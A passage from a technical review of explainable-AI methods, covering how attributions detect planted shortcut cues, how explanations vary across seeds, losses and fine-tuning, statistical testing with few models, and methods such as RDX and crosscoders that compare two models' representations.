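where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the first image also reduces the loss on the second. They then take the derivative of this score with respect to the pixels of the training image and plot it as a heatmap.

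To test the method on a planted cue, they fine-tuned an ImageNet network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square added to the corner of the training images of sheep. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such image, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which looks reasonable but doesn't explain the mistake, because a heatmap of that image can't show the missing square. The most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and the new heatmap of that training image highlighted the square.

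The user would have learned little from the ranking alone, because the sheep in the training data had the square anyway. The heatmap draws attention to the square. However, this is a single example, and Bacha and George don't show a heatmap for a network that was trained on the same squares but learned to ignore them. A red square has sharp edges and a striking colour, so it might stand out in that heatmap too.

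They also checked whether the highlighted pixels affect training. For 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, they kept only some of the training image's pixels, filled in the rest with the dataset's average and took one more training step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage remained statistically significant when they kept up to 60% of the pixels.

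A further experiment used 17 networks and put a patch on a growing share of the dog images, from none to all. As the share rose, the networks relied more on the patch, and a larger fraction of the brightest pixels in the training images fell inside it. This experiment supports the method better than the sheep example does. But its test images were ships with the same patch, so the researchers had already included the cue in the method's input.

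With training feature attribution, the engineer no longer has to come across a tagged test image. She still needs access to the training data, which the developer of a medical network may not share, and she has to recognise that a highlighted tag is a problem.

### Starting from the model's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for suspicious concepts without a list of candidates or the training data. They need the frozen network and a separate set of images with correct class labels. For each class, they cut patches from the images that the network assigns to it and record the patches' activations. They then approximate the activations as sums of a few concept vectors, using no negative numbers. The user can inspect each concept by looking at the patches that activate it most.

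To find the spurious ones among them, the method uses the network's errors. Suppose a waterbird classifier relies partly on water in the background. When it misses a waterbird, the bird is there but the water probably isn't. When it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the water is probably there. Vitry and colleagues change the activations of each misclassified image by one gradient step that reduces the loss, and check which concepts this switches on or off. The bias score of a concept is

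S = ½ (E₁ + E₂)

where E₁ is the increase in the share of missed images in which the concept is active, and E₂ is the decrease in the corresponding share of wrongly included images. For example, if the step raises the share for "sea" from 10% to 80% among missed waterbirds and lowers it from 90% to 30% among the landbirds, then S = ½ (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. The method flags concepts above 0.55.

On Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images had the matching background, concepts above this threshold mostly represented background. On average, more than 80% of the pixels in the patches that activated them most lay outside the bird. The method flagged about four concepts per network. Their activity correlated with the type of background in the test images at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.15 for other pairings of concept and background.

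The results were weaker for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. The flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.12 for the others. Either the method missed much of the networks' reliance on gender, or the networks relied on something that only partly coincides with gender. Vitry and colleagues suspect that their small patches do not capture something as complex as gender well.

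When Vitry and colleagues suppressed the top-ranked flagged concepts in the frozen networks, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by as much as 17.9 points for Waterbirds and 10.4 points for CelebA. This is further evidence that the networks used these concepts, even where they don't match the annotated cue.

Vitry and colleagues also trained unbiased networks on coloured handwritten digits, where any concept the method flags is a false alarm. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, but the method flags everything above 0.55, so it could still produce false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce them, but the method would then miss some real cues.

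The method also depends on images that break the pattern. If every child before puberty in the engineer's audit set has the hospital tag and no other child does, a network that relies on the tag will classify those images correctly. Its remaining mistakes will involve other stages of development, and the gradient step will have no missing or misplaced tag to correct.

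## Models with equal accuracy but different training

The explanations of two models can differ because of a planted cue, but also because the networks started from different random weights, had different layers frozen or were trained with different losses. Several studies vary these details without planting a cue, and keep accuracy roughly level. They measure how much explanations change when there is no cue, so they can't test whether a method would find one.

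### Different random starts

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) covers four tasks: judging the sentiment of financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, and whole film reviews, and naming a person's profession from a short biography. For each task and each of four pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each), the researchers trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the language model. The classifiers in each of the 16 pairs gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts.

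The researchers then took the 25% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the two sets overlapped:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In one example, both classifiers classified a sentence about a suspense film as positive. Each explanation selected six tokens, but only "at" and "yarn" were in both sets, so J was 20% (two of ten distinct tokens). In another example, J was 100%. For two sets chosen at random, J would be about 14%, because on average 1/16 of the tokens would be in both sets and 7/16 in at least one.

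They also compared the first classifier with a copy whose top layers had random weights, a milder form of the random-weights test for images. These are the average overlaps over the 16 combinations:

| Method | Two trained classifiers (%) | Trained classifier and copy with random top layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

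Only Kernel SHAP clearly separates the two comparisons. With the three gradient methods, the copy that can no longer do the task resembles the trained classifier about as much as a second trained classifier does. The design makes this result more likely because the copy keeps the first classifier's language model, including any layers that fine-tuning changed, whereas the second classifier's was fine-tuned separately. The gradient scores also have no sign, so they don't show the direction of each word's effect, which may be mainly what new top layers change.

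The two trained classifiers agree on up to 98% of labels. The researchers treat them as functionally equivalent and conclude that the explanation methods fail the test, but this level of agreement is well short of functional equivalence. As the researchers point out, texts are also redundant. If a review calls a film "moving" and "funny", one classifier may rely on the first word and the other on the second, and correct explanations would then differ. An overlap of 65% may therefore reflect errors in the explanation method, real differences between the classifiers or both. To detect a planted cue, a researcher needs to know the total variation between runs, whatever its source.

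In another test, the researchers deleted tokens in order of importance until the predicted label changed. On single sentences from film reviews, the label from BERT with random top layers changed after they deleted 26% of the tokens in Kernel SHAP's order, compared with 49% in a random order. They count this as a failure too, because the method does well on a model that has not learned the task. That judgment seems too strict, because a network with random top layers still responds to some words more than others, and a correct explanation of it should find those words faster than chance.

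### Frozen and fully fine-tuned news classifiers

Two runs are too few to estimate how widely explanations vary. In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, Bogaert and Standaert trained two kinds of classifier to tell opinion pieces from news reports in a collection of 10,000 French texts. Both kinds started from CamemBERT, a French language model. For one, they fine-tuned all of CamemBERT's weights, and for the other, they froze the weights and trained only a classifier on top. They trained 200 classifiers of each kind from different random seeds.

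From each group of 200 classifiers, Bogaert and Standaert kept the 100 most accurate. Both groups then averaged 96% on the 1,000 test texts. The best and worst of the kept classifiers did not differ significantly, but at this level of accuracy they could still be about 1.2 percentage points apart. Even classifiers with exactly equal accuracy can behave differently, because two that make 40 errors each can disagree about as many as 80 texts.

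To explain the predictions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, keeping the total constant, until every word has a share. Bogaert and Standaert summarise the results for a text with two quantities:

signal = variance, over the words, of each word's mean score over the seeds

noise = mean, over the words, of each word's variance over the seeds

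Suppose a text has two words and a model is trained with two different seeds. The first word scores 0.8 with one seed and 0.6 with the other, and the second scores 0.2 and 0.4. The mean scores are 0.7 and 0.3, and the signal is their variance, 0.04. Each word's score has a variance of 0.01 over the seeds, so the noise is 0.01 and the ratio is 4. If the ratio were far below 1, the choice of seed would largely determine which word scored higher.

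The frozen classifiers had significantly less noise than the fine-tuned ones, with no significant difference in signal. In a short text about the police, the frozen classifiers on average emphasised the words for "policemen" and "rushed" more, while the fine-tuned ones emphasised the closing phrase "according to the journalists" more. These averages come from a single text, but they cover 100 classifiers, so one unusual random seed can't explain them. Simplifying the models did not always reduce the noise. It did not fall when Bogaert and Standaert stored each weight with only four bits.

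They warn that freezing hides the sensitivity to randomness more than it removes it. All 100 frozen classifiers share one copy of CamemBERT, which came from a single random pretraining run. Another run might have led to quite different explanations, but few researchers can afford to repeat the pretraining.

The seed baseline for a fully fine-tuned altered model should come from clean models that were also fully fine-tuned. This matters when the reference model is a frozen pretrained network, because retraining its final classifier from five seeds will probably give five similar explanations. Almost any fine-tuned network will then look unusual beside them.

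### The same features with a different loss

Explanations can change considerably even when the features stay frozen. *How to Probe* trains linear classifiers on the same frozen image networks with two losses. The usual one, cross-entropy, first turns all the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Binary cross-entropy instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

Cross-entropy leaves part of the classifier undetermined. If z is the list of frozen features and w_k holds the weights for class k, the probability of class k is

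exp(w_k·z) / Σⱼ exp(w_j·z)

Adding the same vector v to every class's weights multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(v·z), which cancels out. The predictions and the loss stay the same for every image, but each class score gains the term v·z, and most explanation methods explain the class score.

For example, suppose the cat-and-dog classifier's score for "dog" is s and its score for "cat" is −s, where s again stands for shape. Adding 2c to both, where c stands for fur colour, gives s + 2c and −s + 2c. The difference between the scores is still 2s, so fur colour has no effect on the probabilities. For a dark dog, gradient times input gives shape and colour the values (1, 0) under the original "dog" score and (1, 2) under the new one. An engineer would conclude that the second classifier relies mainly on colour. If she explained the difference between the two class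 scores instead, she would get (2, 0) for both classifiers.

In one example, *How to Probe* compares two classifiers that make identical predictions for every input. The test image is a grid of photographs from different classes, and the score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the photograph of the class being explained. With LRP, one classifier scores 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

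Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom, because raising all class scores together increases the loss for the wrong classes. The table shows the same measure for LRP on ResNet-50 networks with four kinds of pretraining. CLIP uses captioned images, and the other three use unlabeled images.

| Pretraining | Cross-entropy (%) | Binary cross-entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 |
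| MoCo v2 | 50 | 80 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 |

In three vision transformers, a type of image network, switching the loss changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points but raised localisation scores by 0.4 to 15.7 points, depending on the network and the explanation method. However, scores for Gradient times input and Grad-CAM improved consistently only in B-cos networks, whose architecture is designed to be explained.

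The frozen features still limit what the heatmaps can show, but *How to Probe* finds that the choice of loss affects the heatmaps more than the type of pretraining does.

A higher localisation score doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation method is more accurate. In a model trained with cross-entropy, the score for "dog" may depend on the other photographs in the grid through the term v·z. The heatmap then explains the score correctly but is misleading about the prediction, where the term cancels. Both models in a pair should therefore be trained with the same loss function. Otherwise, their explanations may differ because of a term that doesn't affect any decision.

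### Sentences with known gender words

In the studies so far, nobody knew which words or pixels the explanations should have highlighted. To provide that information, Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026), in *GECOBench*, took 1,610 sentences about people from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular novels and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. A classifier has to identify which version it is given.

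In the easier of the two datasets, all gendered words change, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In the harder one, only the words referring to the grammatical subject change, so the same sentence becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". Four people annotated the sentences because GPT-4 had been inconsistent at finding the right words.

The correct answer comes from the data. Wilming and colleagues count a word as potentially important only if it is statistically associated with the label. "Kitchen" appears equally often in the male, female and non-binary versions, so it provides no information about the label, whereas "she" does. They measure an explanation's agreement with this standard by its mass accuracy:

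MA = Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

where sⱼ is the importance of word j, scaled so that all the scores are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and hⱼ is 1 for the changed words and 0 for the others. Suppose the first two of four words are correct and the explanation gives (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1). Its mass accuracy is 0.9, even though it leaves out the second word. This is deliberate, because a network may need only one of the gendered words. Importance on the wrong words does lower the score.

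Wilming and colleagues trained BERT in four ways and trained a small network with a single attention layer from scratch. BERT's embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent its input words, and its attention layers combine information from different words. The accuracies below are averages over five seeds. The learning rates come from an earlier version of the paper, *GECOBench* by Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024).

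| What training changed | Learning rate | Accuracy, all gendered words (%) | Accuracy, subject only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.01 | 98.7 | 90.2 |
| Classifier, and embeddings from scratch | 0.0001 | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| Classifier, and fine-tuned embeddings | 0.01 | 99.8 | 97.4 |
| Classifier, and fine-tuned embeddings and attention layers | 0.000005 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Small network, everything from scratch | 0.01 | 99.5 | 85.1 |

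The networks have nearly equal accuracy on the first dataset but not on the second, where the small network's accuracy also has a standard deviation of 14.6 points across seeds.

Among eight explanation methods, Integrated Gradients did best for BERT compared with random scores. LIME and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, were also among the best. None of them matched a baseline that ignores the network and scores each word by its covariance with the label. That baseline has an advantage because the standard of correctness is also a statistical association with the label.

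Most methods had a mass accuracy below 0.25 on the subject-only dataset and often exceeded 0.25 on the other. Part of this gap arises because fewer words change in the subject-only dataset. In the seven-word example sentence, two words change in that dataset and three in the other, so random scores would give average mass accuracies of 2/7 (0.29) and 3/7 (0.43), respectively.

Mass accuracy also depended on how BERT was trained. On the dataset with all gendered words, it was higher for the two networks with new or fine-tuned embeddings and frozen attention layers than for the other two. In one sentence, gradient times input gave high importance to "she" in the network with retrained embeddings, but to the name "Bella" in the one with fine-tuned attention layers. Wilming and colleagues describe a dependence on the number of fine-tuned layers, but the network with the most fine-tuned layers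 did worse than the two in which only the embeddings and the classifier changed. Its learning rate was also 2,000 times lower than that of the other network with fine-tuned embeddings, so its embeddings may hardly have changed. Wilming and colleagues chose the settings to reach similar accuracy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of which layers were trained from that of the learning rate.

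### A biased model or a bad explanation?

Wilming and colleagues attribute part of BERT's low mass accuracy to gender bias from its pretraining. If BERT associates kitchens with women and the classifier makes some use of this, a correct explanation would highlight "kitchen" and lose mass accuracy, because the word is unrelated to the label in this dataset. The low score would then result from a fault in the model rather than in the explanation.

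The small network supports this interpretation, since it was trained on no other text and its explanations scored higher overall. Its gradient times input explanations scored close to the covariance baseline. But the network is also much simpler than BERT. Gradient times input is exact for a linear model, and it may work better on one attention layer than on BERT's many, whether or not BERT is biased.

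The high accuracies also limit how much the bias can affect decisions. Every sentence with "kitchen" appears in all its versions, so a network that based the label on that word would misclassify most of them. The frozen BERT with a new classifier is 98.7% accurate when all gendered words change, so any reliance on "kitchen" can affect its confidence but rarely its decisions. A verification test could measure this reliance by replacing "kitchen" with a neutral word and recording how the output changes.

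Words that are unrelated to the label can also help a network predict it. Wilming and colleagues mention such inputs, which are called suppressor variables. For example, let one input be x₁ = y + n, where y is the target and n is unrelated noise, and let the other be x₂ = n. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals y. It depends on x₂ as much as on x₁, so a correct explanation has to include x₂, but the data-based standard would count this as an error. Something similar may happen in the subject-only dataset. If a sentence contains both "he" and "her", the network has to identify which person is the subject, and the words that help with this are the same in every version.

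Mass accuracy measures whether an explanation picks out the words associated with the label in the data. Comparing two models tests whether the explanation reflects the words each network uses. The two tests agree only if the network uses exactly the words associated with the label.

### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a network's saliency maps while barely changing its accuracy. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) demonstrated this by training networks for that purpose. Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Elangovan and Ting (2026) call such systematic changes "semantic drift" in *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* and study them in networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and COVID-19.

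Elangovan and Ting (2026) give detailed results in a second paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They start three architectures from ImageNet weights, freeze the pretrained layers for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), and train all layers for the next ten. They then compare each network at epoch 8 with itself at epoch 19. Between these epochs, the AUC, which measures how well a network ranks the classes (1 is perfect), rises from about 0.97 to at least 0.99. To exclude changes that come from corrected mistakes, they use only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classify correctly at both epochs.

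They apply LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights every position in a feature map by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order gradients to set its weights. The researchers mark the pixels above 20% of the maximum and divide the area marked at both epochs by the area marked at either. They also report the correlation between the two full maps.

| Method | Network | Overlap of marked areas | Correlation of maps |
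|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They describe the ranking as completely reversed, but ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods.

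The correlations, which they treat as secondary, lead to the opposite judgement of ResNet50V2, whose maps have the highest correlation under both methods. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest overlap and the lowest correlation. Large marked areas might explain this, because they overlap regardless of the pattern inside them. Two random areas that each cover 80% of an image would have an average overlap of about 0.67. How stable an explanation appears therefore depends on the similarity measure as well as the explanation method.

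These figures don't show whether the explanations should have changed. Fine-tuning altered the networks and improved their performance, so a correct method might well produce different heatmaps. A useful baseline would be how much the maps vary when training has little effect. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) proposes tracking the change in attributions from one epoch to the next in text classifiers, and claims that this change often becomes small before validation accuracy peaks. In the X-ray study, the change between epochs 18 and 19 could serve as a baseline for the change between epochs 8 and 19.

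### Counting trained models instead of images

Elangovan and Ting report that all the differences between architectures are highly significant (p < 0.001). Their sample consists of images, so the test supports the conclusion that these particular trained networks differ on X-rays of this kind. It doesn't show that InceptionV3 would again have a higher overlap than DenseNet201 if both were retrained from different seeds.

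A simple model makes the problem precise. Suppose each trained model has its own typical score, which varies between seeds with standard deviation σ_m, and the score for a single image varies around it with standard deviation σ_i. With M models and n images per model, the average score for one way of training has a standard error of

√(σ_m²/M + σ_i²/(Mn))

If the standard deviation between models (σ_m) is 0.05 and the standard deviation between images (σ_i) is 0.15, the standard error for one model and 2,430 images is 0.050. A researcher who ignores the variation between models and treats the images as independent replications gets 0.003, which is about 16 times too small. Adding images can't reduce the error due to variation between models, but training five models instead of one lowers the standard error to 0.022. A researcher testing whether a way of training changes the explanations therefore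 has to use the number of trained models, not images, as the sample size.

With only a few models, a permutation test can check whether the difference between altered and clean models exceeds the seed baseline, without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose a researcher trains three altered and three clean models and predicts that the altered ones will give more importance to the hospital tag. For each model, she averages the importance of the tag over all test images, so that every model contributes one number:

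| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.313 |
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.220 |

If the bias in the training data had no effect on these scores, any three of the six models would be equally likely to be the altered ones. There are 20 ways to choose three models out of six. For each choice, she subtracts the average score of the other three models from the average score of the chosen three. Choosing the three altered models gives a difference of 0.093, and the p-value is the share of the 20 choices that give a difference at least that large. Every altered model scores higher than every clean one, so only that choice qualifies and p = 1/20 = 0.05. If the second clean model had scored 0.29 instead of 0.25, swapping it with the altered model that scored 0.28 would give a larger difference than the real one, so two of the 20 choices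 would qualify and p would be 0.10.

The number of models limits how strong the evidence can be:

| Altered and clean models | Possible splits | Smallest one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With a single pair of models, the test cannot give a p-value below 0.5, however large the difference. Three models of each kind are just enough to test one prediction whose direction the researcher fixed in advance, but too few to compare many methods. If she tested eight methods that all ignored the tag, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Correcting for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight gives about 0.006, which five models of each kind can reach.

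Sometimes only one altered model is available, for example because a developer supplied it. A permutation test comparing it with 19 clean models has 20 possible splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. The result applies to that one model and provides little evidence of what the same biased data would do in another training run.

A small p-value also doesn't identify the cause of a difference. If the altered models were trained with a different learning rate or loss from the clean ones, the permutation test would detect that effect as readily as the tag's. Wilming and colleagues trained five networks in each way, enough for a comparison of any two ways to reach a p-value of 0.004, but a significant result still wouldn't show whether the layers or the learning rates caused the difference.

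## Methods that compare the internal representations of two models

The studies so far explain each model separately and then compare the two explanations. If the models are nearly alike, most of each explanation describes what they have in common, and a small difference is easy to overlook. Other methods analyse both models together and explain only the difference. Most of these compare representations, the lists of numbers that a network's layers compute for each input.

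Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that an explanation of one model cannot account for a change between two. Suppose a medical chatbot stops recommending urgent care after an update, and a feature attribution shows that the updated model gives heavy weight to the word "mild". This weight explains the change only if the earlier model gave the word less. But the comparison they propose starts from a separate explanation of each model, so it cannot recover a difference that both explanations leave out.

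### Why separate concepts can hide a difference

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) introduce RDX in *Representational Difference Explanations*. The method first computes the difference between two models' representations, then picks images to illustrate it. They had found that concept-based methods often fail to show known differences between models. Matrix factorisation, for example, breaks activations into weighted concepts, as Vitry and colleagues' method does, and illustrates each concept with the images that have the largest weights for it.

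Two similar models yield almost the same concepts, so the user sees almost the same images for both. The images with the largest weights are the typical ones, on which the models tend to agree. The models differ in the smaller weights of harder images. A user who looks up one of these harder images has to combine several concepts mentally. In one example, an ordinary 5 is represented as a mixture of a concept for strange 5s and 8s and a concept for normal 8s.

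### How RDX works

RDX runs the same images through both networks, A and B. For each image i, it ranks all the other images by their distance from i in A's representation, so D_A(i, j) = 1 means that j is i's nearest neighbour. It does the same for B. Ranks are comparable even if one network produces much larger numbers than the other.

The next step compares the ranks:

G(i, j) = tanh(γ · (D_A(i, j) − D_B(i, j)) / min(D_A(i, j), D_B(i, j)))

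A negative value means that the two images are closer in A than in B. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ, which is 0.05 or 0.1 in the experiments, controls how quickly the result approaches these limits. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to changes among close neighbours. Suppose j is i's nearest neighbour in A but the 101st nearest in B. With γ = 0.1, G is almost −1. If the ranks are 500 and 600, they also differ by 100, but G is only −0.02.

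RDX then converts G into affinities, exp(−5G), and averages the affinities for the two directions of each pair. Before averaging, the first pair in the example has an affinity of about 148 and the second about 1.1, while a pair with equal ranks has an affinity of 1. Spectral clustering groups images that have high affinities with each other, and RDX discards the group with the lowest average affinity, where the networks presumably agree. From each remaining group, RDX selects an image and the neighbours with which that image has the highest total affinity, and shows them in a 3 × 3 grid. Each grid contains images that A treats as similar and B does not. Exchanging A and B gives a second set of grids.

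### The digits 3, 5 and 8

Kondapaneni and colleagues first compared a small network at two stages of training, using only handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s to train it. The network was 94% accurate in the first epoch and 98% after the fifth. Matrix factorisation and k-means, which groups images around central examples, each gave nearly identical grids for the two stages. A sparse autoencoder gave different grids, but they misleadingly made the earlier stage look better at separating the digits.

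Some RDX grids showed particular styles of 3, 5 and 8 that only the earlier stage grouped together. Other grids showed difficult 3s and 5s that only the later stage grouped correctly, and none of these contained 8s. As a check, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each stage's representation. The two classifiers agreed on 98% of the 8s but only 95% of the 3s and 5s. The higher agreement on 8s supports their absence from the second set of grids, and it is separate evidence because the check uses predictions rather than the distances RDX starts from.

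The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage because each could use only three concepts. With three kinds of digit, the obvious solution is one concept per digit. The sparse autoencoder therefore had three dictionary entries instead of the usual thousands. More concepts might have revealed the difference, but the user would then have had to look through more grids to find it.

### Models with known modifications

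Kondapaneni and colleagues then changed the training labels to create networks with more specific differences. For one network, they labelled every 9 as a 4, so it was not trained to distinguish the two digits. They also added mirrored digits to the training data, with either the original labels or new ones. Each method produced three grids per direction, six in total, and the researchers judged how many showed the expected difference.

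| Pair of networks | RDX | k-means | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9s labelled as 4s, and no modification | difference clearly visible | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 5s labelled as 3s, and 9s labelled as 4s | both modifications clearly visible | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Mirrored digits with old labels, and with new labels | difference clearly visible | confusing | 2 of 6 |

The test with photographs uses a concept bottleneck model of birds. The model scores each image on 112 named properties, such as "spotted wing", and predicts the species from these scores. The researchers treated the list of scores as one representation and deleted a property from it to make a second, so the difference between the two is known exactly. After they deleted "spotted wing", RDX showed grids in which only the reduced representation mixed birds with and without spots. Matrix factorisation showed yellow birds,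 seabirds and black birds for both representations.

Deleting "yellow back" was more informative, because the reduced representation grouped yellow-headed, black-backed birds with black-headed, yellow-backed ones. The property evidently helped separate the two patterns, a role that could not have been inferred from its name alone.

The known differences are large, at least for the digits, and the judges knew what to look for. The experiments also don't test for false alarms. RDX returns a fixed number of groups, so it would produce grids even for two networks that differ only in their random seed. All the digit networks used the same seed, which removes this variation from the comparison but leaves unknown what RDX would return for seed differences alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows one way to check for false alarms, by counting how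 often a description of one model mentions the change made to another.

### The binary success rate

To score the methods, Kondapaneni and colleagues use the binary success rate (BSR). For grids that are supposed to show what is specific to A, it is

BSR = share of pairs (i, j) within the grids for which D_A(i, j) < D_B(i, j)

A grid of nine images has 72 ordered pairs. If 54 of them are closer in A than in B, the grid's BSR is 0.75. RDX scored higher than the other methods in the comparisons of digits, birds and large pretrained networks.

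This is a weak test of RDX's advantage, because RDX selects pairs with D_A < D_B and the BSR then counts such pairs, using the same images and ranks. The other methods pick images using one network at a time. The researchers also chose γ by its effect on the BSR, on one comparison from each group of experiments. If two images are each other's second neighbour in B and third neighbour in A, the BSR counts the pair as a failure, although the user would hardly care about such a small change.

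A variant of RDX gives some idea of how much the choice of distance matters. It replaces ranks with distances divided by the largest distance in each representation, and the BSR can use either kind of distance. These are the scores for the network with 5s labelled as 3s and the unmodified network, in each direction:

| How RDX selects the images | BSR with ranks | BSR with scaled distances |
|---|---|---|
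| Ranks | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.80 and 0.82 |
| Scaled distances | 0.63 and 0.81 | 0.86 and 0.88 |

Each version of RDX seems to do best on the measure that matches it. The published table shows the reverse, but according to the accompanying text, RDX with ranks does worse on scaled distances, so the table's labels for the two measures are probably swapped. Both versions also beat the other methods when the BSR uses scaled distances, so their lead doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct.

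A high BSR also doesn't mean that the grids show the known modification. In the same comparison, RDX with ranks produced three grids of neatly grouped 3s for the unmodified network, while the variant produced one such grid and two unrelated ones. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that two methods can have the same BSR but pick out different things, and recommend looking at the grids as well.

The known labels would allow a more independent test. A network trained with 5s labelled as 3s should mix these two digits, so one could count the pairs of images in its grids that contain one 3 and one 5. In a grid with five 3s and four 5s, 20 of the 36 pairs (56%) are of this kind. If the images were drawn at random from ten equally common digits, about 2% of pairs would be. This score uses no distances, so it would not favour any method.

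### Different representations, same decisions

Two networks can arrange images differently and still make the same decisions. Let s again stand for an animal's shape and c for its fur colour, each +1 or −1. Suppose one network represents an animal as (3s, c) and another as (s, 3c). In the first network, a dark dog is at a distance of 2 from a light dog and 6 from a dark cat. In the second, these distances are reversed, so RDX would show that the first network groups animals by species and the second by colour. But if the classifier on top of each network computes 2s, both networks give the same output for every animal, and neither uses colour to make its decision.

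RDX has an optional alignment step that removes differences of this kind by learning a linear map that makes one representation as similar as possible to the other before comparing the neighbours. Kondapaneni and colleagues used RDX to compare CLIP with a version fine-tuned on photographs of plants and animals. Without alignment, RDX found a group of maples in autumn colours that only CLIP kept together. The group disappeared when they added alignment, which suggests that both networks contained the information but arranged it differently.

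The remaining differences did not always matter for classification either. A linear classifier trained to tell four species of maple apart was 79.6% accurate on the fine-tuned representation and 75.2% on the original CLIP representation. In the five grids specific to the fine-tuned network, 43 of the 45 images belonged to the most common species in their grid, compared with 25 of 45 in the grids specific to CLIP. Fine-tuning on species labels therefore organised the images more by species. But for two of the five grids, both classifiers did reasonably well. For a third, which showed mostly silver maples near rocks and water, the classifier got eight of nine images right using the fine-tuned representation and four using CLIP's.

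An earlier method, RSVC, tests the effect on decisions directly. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona extract concepts from each model separately and then try to match them. They factorise the first model's activations on image patches as

A₁ ≈ U₁W₁

where W₁ contains the concepts and U₁ records how strongly each concept is present in each patch. A linear regression then tries to predict U₁ from the second model's activations. If the predicted and actual strengths of a concept correlate highly, the second model contains that concept in some form, even if no single concept of its own matches it. In one example, both models represent the sky behind a blue jay, but the second represents the bird's tail poorly. As a baseline, RSVC also predicts U₁ from the first model's own activations.

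In the replacement test, the researchers substitute the predicted strengths of one concept for the actual ones, rebuild the first model's activations and run its classifier. They compare the result with a replacement based on the first model's own activations. If the predicted class rarely changes, the first model's decisions depend little on what the second model fails to represent. The test doesn't show how the second model reaches its own decisions without the concept.

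### One dictionary for two language models

For language models, researchers often compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a chat model that developers fine-tuned from it to answer users. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to such a pair. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and describes them with a single list of active features, where a feature is an entry in the shared dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the reconstructions as

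base activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

The strength fⱼ of feature j is the same in both lines, but each model has its own direction dⱼ for the feature. If the chat model needs a feature and the base model doesn't, training should shrink the base direction to zero. The label of a feature therefore depends on the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

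Δ is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9 and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

### How the training penalty creates false labels

The original crosscoder keeps its list of active features short with an L1 penalty, which charges each feature for its strength times the combined length of its directions:

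penalty = μ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

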